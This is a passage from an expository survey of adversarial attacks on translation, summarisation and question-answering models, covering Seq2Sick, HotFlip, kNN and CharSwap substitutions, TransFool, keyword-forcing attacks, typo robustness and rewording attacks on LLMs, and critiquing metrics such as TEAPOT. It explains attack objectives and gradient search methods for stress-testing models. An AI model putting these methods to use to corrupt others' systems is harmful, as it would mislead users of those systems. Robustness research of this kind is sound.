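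The Mahathir example shouldn't count under Morris and colleagues' definition, because the model got the original text wrong. Cheng and colleagues don't describe a filter for such cases. A fair test requires checking the original outputs first, then judging whether each new output is wrong for the source it came from.

One example is closer to a real error. The source reported that flooding on the Yangtze "remains serious" although water levels had fallen on parts of the river. Seq2Sick changed "on" to "that" and "remains" to "becomes", and the summariser produced "flooding in water recedes in river". The altered source is ungrammatical and slightly different in meaning, but it still describes the flood as serious, and the summary leaves that out.

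### The claim that meaning survives

To support their claim that their examples keep the original meaning, Cheng and colleagues rely on the sentiment check mentioned earlier, in which an online tool's sentiment label changed for 2.2% of 500 news sentences. They conclude that almost all the examples keep the same "semantic classification", but acknowledge that words with nearby embeddings can have different meanings.

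That conclusion needs a control, because two unrelated news reports can easily get the same sentiment label. Suppose the tool gave 98.9% of news sentences one label and the rest another. Two sentences picked at random would then get different labels only about 2.2% of the time, the same rate as in the experiment. The paper doesn't report how the labels were distributed, so the low rate could mean that the changes preserved meaning or just that the tool gives nearly every sentence the same label. A good control would be to replace the same number of words at random and see whether the label changes more often.

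The check also covered only summarisation, where the attack changes the smallest share of the words. It left out translation, where the attack turned the caption about a child splashing into "A children is unionists in the water".

The translator rendered the original sentence as "Ein Kind im Wasser" ("a child in the water"), leaving out the splashing. It rendered the altered version as "Kinder sind in der Wasser" ("children are in the water"), followed by a marker for an unknown word. The article "der" is wrong, but the change from "Kind" to "Kinder" is correct because the altered source has "children". The output counts as a successful attack because "Wasser" has moved from fourth place to fifth.

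The paper assesses grammar by relying on perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 100 means each word is, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 100 equally likely words.

| Sentences | DUC2003 | DUC2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 102.02 | 121.09 |
| Non-overlapping attack | 114.02 | 149.15 |
| One keyword | 159.54 | 199.01 |
| Two keywords | 352.12 | 384.80 |

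Cheng and colleagues conclude from these scores that the examples keep their original syntactic structure. The non-overlapping results, where perplexity rises by 12% and 23%, give this some support. But with two keywords, perplexity more than triples, and the paper reports no score for three.

Perplexity also understates how odd the new words are, because it averages over the whole sentence. On DUC2003, the two-keyword attack changed 5.57 of 35.5 words. If those words account for the entire rise in perplexity, each is typically about 2,700 times less probable than the word it replaced. (This is e^(35.5 × ln(352.12/102.02) / 5.57), assuming that the score pools all the words in the set.) For the non-overlapping attack, the same calculation gives a factor of about 4.

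### When the keyword was already in the source

Keyword attacks can also succeed by changing the source's meaning so that the target keywords fit it. In the "police arrest" example, the original source began "north korea is entering its fourth winter of chronic food shortages". Seq2Sick changed "korea" to "detectives" and "entering" to "apprehended", and the summary became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". Both the altered source and the summary are absurd, but "police arrest" is a fair condensation of detectives apprehending something.

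Cheng and colleagues noticed that the words their attack inserts tend to occur alongside the keyword in the training data. They think the model has learned these associations but attends to the wrong part of the sentence. That may be right in some cases, but the simpler explanation for this one is that the attack put the idea of a police arrest into the source and the summary included it.

A translation example falls between the two. The attack changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump in the air" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air" to get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into the German. "Hund" correctly translates "dog", but the translator made a mistake in producing "sitzt", since nothing in the new source corresponds to it.

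Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, measured how often this happens. They ran Seq2Sick with one keyword per sentence on an English-to-Chinese Transformer, using 1,418 news sentences. It succeeded 59.17% of the time. They then looked up each Chinese keyword in a bilingual dictionary and called an example invalid if the altered source contained an English translation of the keyword that the original didn't. By that test, 44.22% of the successes were invalid. Only about 33% of the attacks were left as possible errors by the translator:

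59.17% × (1 − 0.4422) ≈ 33.0%

Even that figure is probably too high. A dictionary lookup catches "dog" for "Hund", but may miss related words such as "detectives" for "police", and it doesn't check whether the rest of the sentence kept its meaning. A tester can build the lookup into the attack by banning the keyword's translations from the source. Michel and colleagues suggested a similar rule in 2019, under which a keyword in the output counts only if its translation is absent from the source.

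Wu and colleagues reverse the task. They pick a word in the source, forbid any change to it, and count a success only if every dictionary translation of that word disappears from the output. With its objective reversed to suit this task, Seq2Sick succeeded in 47.19% of cases against the Transformer. Readers rated a sample of 100 of its altered sentences for meaningfulness and judged 21% meaningful, 63% mediocre and 16% meaningless. Protecting the word ensures that its translation didn't disappear because the word itself was changed, but it doesn't make the rest of the sentence readable.

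Sadrizadeh and colleagues judged Seq2Sick more harshly after adapting it to a third goal, reducing a translation's BLEU score to less than half its original value. The attack succeeded on only 24% to 36% of sentences across two Transformer translators and three target languages. The successful examples had an average sentence-encoder similarity to the originals of 0.52 to 0.60, below the minimum of 0.8 that TextBugger requires. Sadrizadeh and colleagues did not consider them valid adversarial examples.

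One of their sentences began "The most eager is Oregon, which is enlisting 5,000 drivers". Seq2Sick changed this to "The most buzz is FREE, which is chooseing Games comments". The French output began "Le plus buzz est GRATUIT", an almost word-for-word translation. BLEU fell because the source had become a different sentence, so the drop is little evidence of a translation error.

### Are these models more robust than image classifiers?

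Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are intrinsically more robust than image classifiers. They argue that changes to the input are always visible because it consists of separate words, and that any particular output is hard to reach because the number of possible outputs is almost infinite. They add that some sentences may be impossible to make a model produce.

Systems that turn images or sound into sentences make it possible to separate the two reasons, because they have the huge output space without the discrete input. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on Seq2Sick, attacked an image captioner. They chose a random caption that the model had given to another image, then altered the picture imperceptibly to make the model produce that exact caption. This worked 95.8% of the time in a test with 1,000 images. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018)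 reports a 100% success rate in making the speech recogniser DeepSpeech transcribe a recording as any chosen phrase. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) reports the same for full sentences, using nearly inaudible changes, on Lingvo, a more modern recogniser.

A large output space therefore gives little protection when the input is continuous. The captions in that experiment were all sentences the model already produced for some image, so it did not show whether an attacker could make the model produce other sentences. A large output space makes any one chosen sentence rare, but it also contains more wrong sentences, which helps an attacker with a less specific goal. Cheng and colleagues themselves found it trivial to change an output in some way.

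Discrete input makes text harder to attack, but this is also true for text classifiers, which TextBugger fooled easily. The advantage comes from text itself, so it is little evidence that a translator or summariser is stable. It also depends on someone reading the source and noticing the change.

Cheng and colleagues base their comparison of text with images on published image results and the difficulty of their own search on text. They did not attack an image classifier under comparable conditions, and the difficulty may only reflect their search method. Wu and colleagues' gradient attack succeeded in 72.91% of cases against a Transformer on which Seq2Sick succeeded in 47.19%, with the same protected words and slightly fewer changes to the source.

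## Keeping the source sentence close in translation attacks

Seq2Sick often succeeds by turning the source into a different sentence. A simpler attack replaces one or a few words and restricts the possible replacements in advance. Michel and colleagues built three such attacks, which differ only in the replacements they allow. All three use the search method from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), an attack on classifiers that read text letter by letter. In one news item, HotFlip changed "mood" to "mooP", and the classifier went from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech".

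### Estimating the gain from one replacement

A 20-word sentence and a vocabulary of 40,000 words give about 800,000 ways to replace one word. Trying each of them would take a separate run of the translator. The gradient provides an estimate for all of them after one forward and one backward pass:

gain ≈ (ŵ − wᵢ) · ∇L

Here wᵢ is the embedding of the word at position i, ŵ is the embedding of a candidate replacement, and ∇L is the gradient, with respect to wᵢ, of a loss that rises as the translation gets worse. The attack makes the replacement with the largest estimated gain over all positions and words.

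Suppose the source is "The train leaves at nine", "leaves" has the embedding (1.0, 1.0), and the gradient there is (2.0, −1.0). For "departs", the difference between the embeddings is (0.2, −0.1), so the estimated gain is 0.2 × 2.0 + (−0.1) × (−1.0) = 0.5. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Replacement for "leaves" | Embedding | Difference | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
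| departs | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| arrives | (1.6, 1.2) | (0.6, 0.2) | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| purple | (3.0, 0.0) | (2.0, −1.0) | 5.0 | −1.0 |

The attack picks "purple", which improves the translation score. The estimate treats the loss as a straight line, but real losses curve. The last column assumes a curve that subtracts 1.2 times the squared length of the move, which barely changes the result for "departs" but cancels the whole gain for "purple". Because the estimate grows with distance, the search favours distant words, where the estimate is least reliable.

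The loss itself is also an approximation:

L = Σₜ log(1 − p(yₜ | x̂, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

The term for step t rises as the correct word yₜ becomes less likely, given the changed source x̂ and all the correct words before it. In real use, one early mistake affects every later word, which this loss does not capture. The loss also rises when the translator only shifts probability from yₜ to a synonym.

A random control shows how much the gradient contributes to an attack. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) describes one for GPT-2, an early language model. The control replaces tokens in the same positions as the gradient attack but chooses the replacements at random.

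### Near neighbours and swapped letters

With no restriction on its word substitutions, Michel and colleagues' attack replaced "Pourquoi" ("why") in "Pourquoi faire cela ?" with "construisant" ("building"). Such nonsense is typical, and *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that gradient-guided swaps still tend to produce it. It finds that swaps suggested by a masked language model read much better and also fool the models.

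The first restricted attack, kNN, can replace a word only with one of its ten nearest neighbours in the translator's source embeddings. Near neighbours are more likely to be related in meaning, and the linear estimate is more accurate over short distances. In the train example, this restriction would rule out "purple". But the attack would then choose "arrives" over "departs" because it has the larger gain, and "arrives" reverses the meaning of the sentence.

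The published examples have the same problem. kNN replaced "Pourquoi" ("why") with the nonsensical "interrogez" ("interrogate"). Both words relate to asking, but "Pourquoi" introduces a question, while "interrogez" is a verb. In "Si seulement je pouvais me muscler aussi rapidement" ("if only I could build my muscle this fast"), kNN replaced "aussi" with "plsu", a misspelling of "plus" ("more") that had its own entry in the vocabulary. A reader who corrects the typo gets a wish to build muscle faster, which is close to the original meaning but not the same.

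Tighter limits on word replacements leave few adversarial examples. In film reviews, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the original word and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common words. With one or two replacements, they found only 41 examples, 2% of the reviews the classifier had labelled correctly.

The second restricted attack, CharSwap, misspells words instead. If a word has more than three letters, the program swaps two adjacent inner letters. If the result is in the vocabulary, the program swaps again, up to a set number of times. If the word is too short or every swap gives a word in the vocabulary, the program repeats the last letter, so "Ils" becomes "Ilss".

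The vocabulary check stops the program from turning one real word into another, such as "trial" into "trail". It also makes the attack stronger. Word-based translators, like the classifiers that TextBugger fooled, treat all unknown words alike, so the gradient can help choose which word to misspell but not how. After three such changes to "Ils le réinvestissent directement en engageant plus de procès", the output shrank from "They direct it directly by engaging more cases" to the French fragment "de plus".

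### When the model splits words into pieces

Most later translation models split unfamiliar words into known pieces called subwords. "Puorquoi" might become "Pu", "or" and "quoi", which preserves part of the word. Michel and colleagues found that CharSwap harmed subword models less than word-based ones.

Subwords also make the gradient estimate less reliable. Michel and colleagues replace subwords, join the text back together and let the translator split it again. Suppose the translator splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and the attack replaces "un" with "re". The translator might then split the new word, "rehappy", into "reh" and "appy", so it never receives the combination of "re" and "happy" for which the gain was estimated. A tester should therefore judge success only after the text has gone through the translator's normal splitting step, as Sadrizadeh and colleagues do.

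Replacing a subword with a near neighbour may not even produce a real word. When kNN attacked a subword translation model, it changed the sentence about Oregon eagerly enlisting drivers, which Seq2Sick also garbled, to "Theve eager is Oregon, C aren enlisting 5,000 drivers". The French output began with "Theve".

### TransFool: similarity and fluency in one objective

TransFool, Sadrizadeh and colleagues' own attack, builds the limits on the source into the quantity it minimises:

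L_adv + α · L_sim + β · L_LM

The first term is the average log-probability of the words in the correct translation, so minimising it makes that translation less likely. The second is the average cosine distance between the original and new tokens at each position. The third is the logarithm of the new sentence's perplexity, a rough measure of fluency. The experiments used α = 20 and β = 1.8, so replacing one token in a 20-token sentence with another at a cosine similarity of 0.6 adds 20 × 0.4 / 20 = 0.4 to the total. If fluency stays the same, the change reduces the total only if it lowers the average log-probability by more than 0.4.

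TransFool measures these distances in a language model's embedding space instead of the translator's. The two models use different vectors, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues trained an extra layer to convert the translator's embeddings into the language model's. They trained this layer together with a GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia text.

Like Seq2Sick, TransFool alternates gradient steps with projection onto real tokens, but it projects onto the token with the highest cosine similarity in the language model's space. The search stops when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its original value, or after 500 iterations. TransFool replaces tokens one for one, so it can't restructure a sentence.

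Seq2Sick also favours changing few words, through a group lasso, but it uses straight-line distance in the translator's embeddings and has no fluency term. Sadrizadeh and colleagues call the choice of embeddings the main difference between the two attacks. When they replaced the language model's embeddings in TransFool with the translator's, sentence-encoder similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78 and perplexity rose from 177 to 193, but the success rate fell only from 69.5% to 68.3%. The language model's embeddings therefore improve the text, but they can't explain why TransFool succeeds more than twice as often as Seq2Sick on the same translator.

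The table shows results for Marian, a family of small translation models that each handle one language pair. An attack succeeds if it cuts the BLEU score by more than half, and the last three columns cover only successful examples.

| English into | Attack | Success rate | Similarity | Perplexity | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | TransFool | 69.4% | 0.83 | 230 | 15.3% |
| French | kNN | 36.5% | 0.76 | 747 | 24.5% |
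| German | TransFool | 69.5% | 0.83 | 192 | 14.5% |
| German | kNN | 39.2% | 0.77 | 675 | 23.1% |
| Chinese | TransFool | 73.8% | 0.87 | 112 | 12.8% |
| Chinese | kNN | 31.1% | 0.80 | 355 | 22.6% |

Against mBART50, a multilingual translator, TransFool succeeded 57.5% to 62.9% of the time.

These examples are much better than Seq2Sick's, but many may still change the meaning. In the Oregon sentence, TransFool replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French output said that Quebec, "which is part of the country's biggest experiment", has 5,000 "pilotes". The translator did make a mistake, since it left out the eagerness and the recruiting. But "Québec" correctly translates the new source, and BLEU counts it as an error because the old reference has "Oregon".

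Sadrizadeh and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by translating the French output back into English. On BLEURT-20, a learned score of similarity in meaning, original sentences scored 0.81 against their back-translations and altered sentences scored 0.73. This comparison doesn't use the old reference translation, so it is better evidence of translation errors than the success rate. The drop is modest, though, and some of it may come from errors in translating odd sentences back into English.

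People also rated 90 of the altered sentences from 0 to 100 for similarity to the original and for fluency. TransFool's sentences averaged 67.8 for similarity and 66.4 for fluency, both higher than the other two attacks' averages. Under the raters' instructions, 67.8 means roughly equivalent, with some details possibly different. That is close enough to keep a sentiment label but not to reuse a reference translation. The averages also exclude sentences on which the two raters differed by 30 points or more. In a separate survey, raters judged the old reference a better translation of the altered source than the model's output, which again suggests real errors.

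TransFool needs gradients, but a tester can take them from a different translation model and query the target only to check for success. Using gradients from Marian, it fooled mBART50 63% to 70% of the time with 23 to 36 queries per sentence. WSLS, an earlier black-box attack, succeeded 40% to 56% of the time with more than 1,200 queries. With gradients from an English-to-German model, TransFool also fooled English-to-French models about 61% of the time. Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that translation models share weaknesses. But some of this transfer doesn't require a shared weakness, because changing "Oregon" to "Quebec" lowers the BLEU score in any language.

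### Editing letters and forcing keywords

In 2017, Facebook's translator turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", and the mistake led to a wrongful arrest. The system had confused two words that differ by one character. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, use this case to argue for tests that target particular errors. Their attack uses the gradient to choose which letters to replace, swap, insert or delete in order to remove a chosen word from the translation or replace it with another.

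The gradient adds little if the goal is only to lower the BLEU score. One edit in every word reduced the French-to-English score to between 4.3 and 5.0 with the gradient and to between 4.9 and 7.0 with random edits. The gradient helped more with the harder task of removing a chosen word from the translation, which took an average of 1.9 character changes in French sources with the gradient and 7.7 without. Ebrahimi and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.61 between the linear estimate and the true increase in loss, which is good enough to sort candidate edits but not to predict the effect of any one of them.

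Like CharSwap, the attack doesn't allow edits that produce a known word, so it can't turn "nacht" ("night") into "nackt" ("naked"). But it may change up to 20% of a text's characters, and those changes can all fall in one word. To replace "competition" in one translation, it turned the German "Wettbewerb" into "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt", from which no reader could recover the original word.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* presents a later keyword attack that measures similarity the way TransFool does. The attack forced "guerre" ("war") into French translations 99.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for Seq2Sick, and "Krieg" into German ones 83.8% of the time, compared with 27.4%. Its successful examples had an average similarity of 0.83 for French and 0.77 for German, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for Seq2Sick.

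Other tests in the paper used the translation model's second-choice word as the keyword, so a successful attack can be harmless. In one test, the attack changed "bureaucracy" to a misspelling of "workforce", and the French for "rescue package" changed from "plan de sauvetage" to "programme de sauvetage". Both French phrases are acceptable translations. Seq2Sick got nearly the same keyword by writing "Programs" into the source sentence.

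### Typing errors and newer translators

Larger translation models handle misspellings far better than the models in these attacks. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, added random typing errors to between 10% and 100% of the words in their source sentences. They measured quality with COMET, a learned metric that compares a translation with the source and a reference, and always gave COMET the source without the added errors. They then estimated how many COMET points each model would lose if every word contained an error. The table gives their estimates for English-to-French translation.

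| Translator | Score on clean text | Swapped letters | Dropped letter | Doubled letter | Neighbouring key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS (one language pair) | 87.7 | −71.0 | −64.3 | −47.4 | −73.4 |
| NLLB (202 languages) | 88.1 | −21.8 | −21.6 | −3.6 | −25.1 |
| Tower (7-billion-parameter language model) | 88.8 | −18.7 | −18.6 | −2.9 | −27.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 | −1.3 | −8.2 |

The four models were almost equally good on clean text, so an ordinary quality test would not have revealed the difference. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because M2M, a multilingual translator with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much quality from swapped letters as OPUS, while a version of NLLB of about the same size did much better. GPT-3.5 lost 20.9 points when translating Korean into English, so a result for one language pair may not hold for another. Because NLLB and GPT-3.5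 kept producing fluent English as the errors increased, a user might not notice that the translation had gone wrong.

Newer models still have trouble with heavy typing errors. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families on five multilingual tasks, with typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. Performance fell as the typo rate rose, including in larger models. The drop was small when models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Even at 70%, the OLMo models lost less than ten points on this task. Performance fell more on reasoning tasks. For translation, *Lius* (2026) gives a few examples from a model that translates into Kupang Malay, a language of eastern Indonesia. The model still recognized "kemudian" ("then") when the first letter was missing, but there are too few examples to establish how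 often it handles such errors.

All these typos were random, so a targeted search would probably do more harm, as it did with classifiers.

*Exposing the Cracks* (2025) corrupts the material that a language model retrieves to help it translate, for instance by replacing a meaning with its opposite. It leaves the source sentences unchanged, so its results don't measure robustness to meaning-preserving changes in the source.

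### Rewording questions to language models

Current language models can fail on whole-sentence rewordings even if they cope with typos. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports mixed results from about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The tests need no reference answers because they are built from 36 rules about how the output should respond to a change in the input. One rule is that paraphrasing the input should leave the output the same. Another is that swapping two entities in an asymmetrical relation should reverse the answer, which catches errors that a search for unwarranted changes would miss.

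Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, gave each model a question and a passage containing the answer, then searched for harmful rewordings of the question, leaving the passage unchanged. A reworded question counted as equivalent if a language model judged that it and the original implied each other. The attack succeeded if the model's answer was faithful to the passage before the rewording but not after. The table shows their strongest black-box attack overall, in which one language model proposes rewordings, another checks them, and the search keeps whichever leads to the worst answer.

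| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

The last column needs care. Those passages contradict common knowledge on purpose, so a model that gives the true answer counts as unfaithful. The first two columns are closer to ordinary use. (The paper gives 100 questions per dataset, but every accuracy figure for these models is a multiple of two percentage points, which suggests 50. Small differences between models could easily be chance.)

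Sharma and colleagues also tried a gradient attack that swaps single tokens, much like Michel and colleagues', on five small open models. It used only replacements that BERT suggested and that kept the question's embedding close to the original. It succeeded 0% to 27% of the time. Rewording whole questions succeeded 15% to 61% of the time and produced more natural questions, so single-token swaps are a weak test of these models.

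In about 23% of the successful black-box attacks, the model refused, hedged or said that it lacked information rather than inventing an answer. The check on meaning was also weaker than the check on answers. On 150 examples, the automatic judge's chance-corrected agreement with two human annotators was 0.64 and 0.68 for equivalence of meaning, and 0.80 and 0.86 for faithfulness of answers, so some of the successful rewordings may have asked a slightly different question. Sharma and colleagues tested mostly small models that don't reason at length before answering, and they leave open whether stronger reasoning models fail the same way.

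## Scoring source and target together: TEAPOT

Attacks on translation models define success differently (a halved BLEU score, a forced keyword, a new word at every position), so their success rates are not directly comparable. None of these definitions accounts for how much the attack changed the source. Michel and colleagues built TEAPOT to measure both how well the source keeps its meaning and how much meaning the target loses.

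When an attack changes "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly", as in the earlier example, "il est très amical" is a correct translation of the new sentence. But it looks like a serious error when compared with a reference translation of the original, such as "il est très hostile", so the attack would count as a success under a score that covers only the target.

### The formulas

Write x for the source, x̂ for the changed source and y for the reference translation. The model translates x as y_M and x̂ as ŷ_M. TEAPOT needs a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, which it applies to the two sources (s_src) and to each output and the reference (s_tgt). The relative decrease in the target score is

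d_tgt = [s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M)] / s_tgt(y, y_M)

or zero if the score does not fall. The success of the attack is the sum of the two parts:

S = s_src(x, x̂) + d_tgt

If the sources have a similarity of 0.85 and the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45, then d_tgt is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 and S is 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.10. S is above 1 whenever the target loses more than the source, and here the target loses 0.25 while the source loses 0.15.

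Michel and colleagues use a relative decrease because some languages are easier to translate than others. Before any attack, one of their models had a chrF score, on a scale of 0–100, of 57.49 on French and 45.68 on Czech. A ten-point drop would be 17% of the French score and 22% of the Czech score.

Counting a rise in score as zero keeps d_tgt between 0 and 1 but biases its average upwards. If a harmless change lowers one translation's score by 10% and raises another's by 10%, the average d_tgt is 5% rather than zero. A tester can measure this bias by scoring a batch of harmless changes alongside the attack.

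### Counting shared words and characters

Michel and colleagues compared three existing measures of similarity. BLEU counts how many of one text's word sequences also occur in the other and penalises texts that are too short. It requires exact matches, so it treats "polt" as being as different from "plot" as "train" is. METEOR matches individual words and also accepts shared stems, synonyms and paraphrases. It can match "story" with "plot", for example, but matching synonyms only works in languages that have the necessary word lists.

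chrF counts sequences of characters. The word "plot" contains the pairs pl, lo and ot, while "polt" contains po, ol and lt, so the two words have no pairs in common despite having the same four letters. The rest of the sentence makes up for this. "The plot is dull" has 12 pairs if spaces are ignored, and nine of them survive the typo. chrF makes the same count for every length from one to six characters and averages the results. It gives more weight to recall (how much of the original is still there) than to precision (how much of the new text comes from the original).

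With those settings, three changes to "The plot is dull" get these scores:

| Changed text | chrF |
|---|---|
| The polt is dull | 57.8 |
| The story is dull | 41.5 |
| The plot is not dull | 70.9 |

The negation scores highest because inserting a word leaves nearly all of the original's character sequences in place. Ignoring spaces is another problem, because it gives "a notable film" and "a not able film" a perfect score of 100.

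### How well the scores match readers' ratings

To choose among the three measures, Michel and colleagues collected ratings of sentence pairs from attacks on an LSTM that translates French into English. Each of the 900 French pairs contained an original source sentence and a changed version. Each of their three attacks supplied 300 of these pairs, divided equally among sentences with one, two and three changed words. Each of the 1,200 English pairs contained a reference translation and the model's output, which came from a changed source in 900 pairs and an unchanged source in 300.

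Two people rated each pair on the 0-to-5 scale described earlier, and a specialist settled disagreements. A 0 means the meaning is completely different or one sentence is meaningless, and a 1 means only the topic is the same. The raters got no instructions about typos.

The table shows each measure's correlation with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none.

| Pairs | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
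|---|---|---|---|
| French sources, all attacks | 0.415 | 0.440 | 0.586 |
| French, unconstrained | 0.274 | 0.572 | 0.599 |
| French, kNN | 0.534 | 0.584 | 0.606 |
| French, CharSwap | 0.274 | 0.319 | 0.383 |
| English translations | 0.357 | 0.478 | 0.497 |

chrF came first throughout, although its lead over METEOR in English could be chance. It also led among sentences with the same number of changed words, so it does more than count edits. Still, a correlation of 0.586 means that chrF accounts for only about a third of the variation in the French ratings (0.586² ≈ 0.34). For CharSwap, which misspells words, the share is about 15%. One possible reason is that readers gave most typos similar ratings, which would leave little variation to explain.

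The choice of measure can change which attack seems to keep the source closer to the original. CharSwap scored higher on chrF than kNN, which swaps in words with nearby embeddings, but kNN scored higher on METEOR in Czech and German, though not in French. Michel and colleagues reply that chrF correlates better than METEOR with readers' ratings, even on kNN's sentences. But that correlation compares kNN's sentences only with one another, so it can't show whether chrF scores misspellings too high as a group. The average reader rating for each attack would help answer that.

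### What the three attacks scored

Michel and colleagues then let each attack change three words per sentence. These are the averages for the word-based LSTM translating French into English, on a scale where the threshold for S is 100:

| Attack | Source chrF | Relative decrease in target chrF | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 74.29 | 25.59 | 99.88 |
| kNN | 77.62 | 15.22 | 92.84 |
| CharSwap | 86.62 | 23.60 | 110.22 |

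CharSwap did nearly as much damage as the unconstrained attack while changing the source about half as much. The kNN attack, which was also meant to preserve meaning, came last. Its limit on replacements raised source similarity by 3.3 points but reduced damage to the target by 10.4 points.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of language, architecture and vocabulary. CharSwap averaged more than 100 in all 12, the unconstrained attack in one (100.53), and kNN in none. Averages slightly below 100 are weak evidence of translation errors, because a faithful translation of the changed source will often lose about as much of the original meaning as the source did.

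Many sentences can fail to exceed 100 even when the average does. TEAPOT's page on PyPI includes a sample run on CharSwap examples in French, with an average source chrF of 86.9 and an average target decrease of 21.1. These sum to 108, but only 65.2% of the sentences exceed 100. The target decrease ranges from 0 at the 5th percentile to 67.2 at the 95th.

Two of the paper's examples mentioned earlier show the same spread. The sentence that shrank to "de plus" has a source chrF of 80.89 and a target decrease of 84.06, totaling 164.95. "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969" has a source chrF of 54.46 and a target decrease of 0. Its two easily readable typos lowered the short source's score by almost half, so the translation would have had to lose more than 45% for the attack to count.

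TEAPOT can also run without references by treating the model's original output as the reference. An attack then succeeds if the two outputs are less alike than the two sources. On the same sample files, the success rate rises from 65.2% to 97.6%. Many of the additional successes may be harmless rewordings, since this mode measures how much the output changed, not whether it got worse. Papers that report a success rate should therefore state which mode they used.

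### LSTMs and Transformers

Michel and colleagues found that kNN hurt Transformers more than LSTMs, while Cheng and colleagues found a Transformer harder to attack with Seq2Sick. The detailed scores partly explain the disagreement. The table gives the relative decrease in target chrF under kNN, with S in brackets.

| Model | Czech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based LSTM | 15.00 (93.08) | 15.59 (93.70) | 15.22 (92.84) |
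| Word-based Transformer | 20.74 (95.68) | 19.97 (97.89) | 18.59 (96.47) |
| Subword LSTM | 15.00 (91.17) | 16.26 (94.00) | 17.12 (95.15) |
| Subword Transformer | 19.02 (92.07) | 18.58 (94.49) | 18.63 (95.17) |

The Transformers lost more in every column. But kNN takes its replacements from each model's own embeddings, so the two architectures received different sentences, and the Transformers' sources were usually changed more. With subword models, this almost offsets the larger loss, so S differs by less than one point. Only the word-based models show a clear gap in S.

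CharSwap and the unconstrained attack both did slightly less damage to the Transformer in all six comparisons. Only kNN did more damage to it, so Michel and colleagues claim only that Transformers seemed less robust to small changes in the embeddings, and they leave the cause open.

Cheng and colleagues compared a subword Transformer with a word-based LSTM, so both the architecture and the tokenization differed. As reported earlier, the attack succeeded less often against the Transformer, even though it altered the source more (the BLEU score between original and altered sources was 0.13 lower). This is good evidence that this Transformer resisted this keyword attack better, but it doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the architecture or how the model would perform against a different attack.

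### Where the sum goes wrong

Suppose an attack changes one letter in "The house is big" to give "The mouse is big", and the translator correctly writes "La souris est grande". The sources have a chrF of 0.69. The translation has a chrF of 0.52 with the reference, "La maison est grande". If the original output matched the reference exactly, then

S = 0.69 + 0.48 = 1.17

The translator made no mistake, but the attack counts as a success because the two nouns are spelled almost alike in English and differently in French.

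A better measure of meaning would handle the mouse example correctly, but adding the two parts would still be risky. Suppose both are calculated from readers' ratings divided by five. A source rated 2, which means that key information differs, contributes 0.4. If the translation's rating falls from 5 to 1, the relative decrease is 0.8 and S is 1.2. The large loss in the target makes up for a source that should have disqualified the example. The two parts are also on different scales, because s_src is a similarity and d_tgt is the fraction of the model's original score that was lost. A weak translator with a score of 0.2 needs to lose only 0.1 for a decrease of 50%.

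Michel and colleagues advise researchers to report both parts and to use S only where they need a single number. A stricter option is a separate minimum for each part, which is how Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, write the criterion:

similarity(x, x̂) > η and s_tgt(y, y_M) − s_tgt(y, ŷ_M) > α

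No amount of damage to the translation can then rescue a source below η.

Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs rated 4 or 5 had a chrF above 78. Setting η at 78 would therefore keep most of the good pairs, but the figure doesn't show how many bad ones would also pass. Suppose that 300 of the 900 pairs were good. The threshold would keep 270 of them, but if 200 of the other 600 also scored above 78, only 57% of the accepted pairs would be good.

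*Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) instead divides the change in the output by the change in the input. The paper measures both changes with sentence embeddings and applies the ratio to summaries attacked with Seq2Sick. The ratio needs no reference, but it becomes unstable when the input barely changes. In two of the paper's examples, the output changes by 0.50 and 0.46, and the input by 0.05 and 0.00. A sum like TEAPOT's would give them 1.45 and 1.46, but their gains are 9.5 and 4,693.82. The second gain depends almost entirely on the constant of 0.0001 that the program adds to avoid dividing by zero.

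Henderson and colleagues also compute the ratio for pairs of ordinary sentences, to learn what is normal for the model. That baseline would be useful with TEAPOT too, provided the ordinary pairs are close in meaning, which two sentences drawn at random usually aren't.

### Translating there and back

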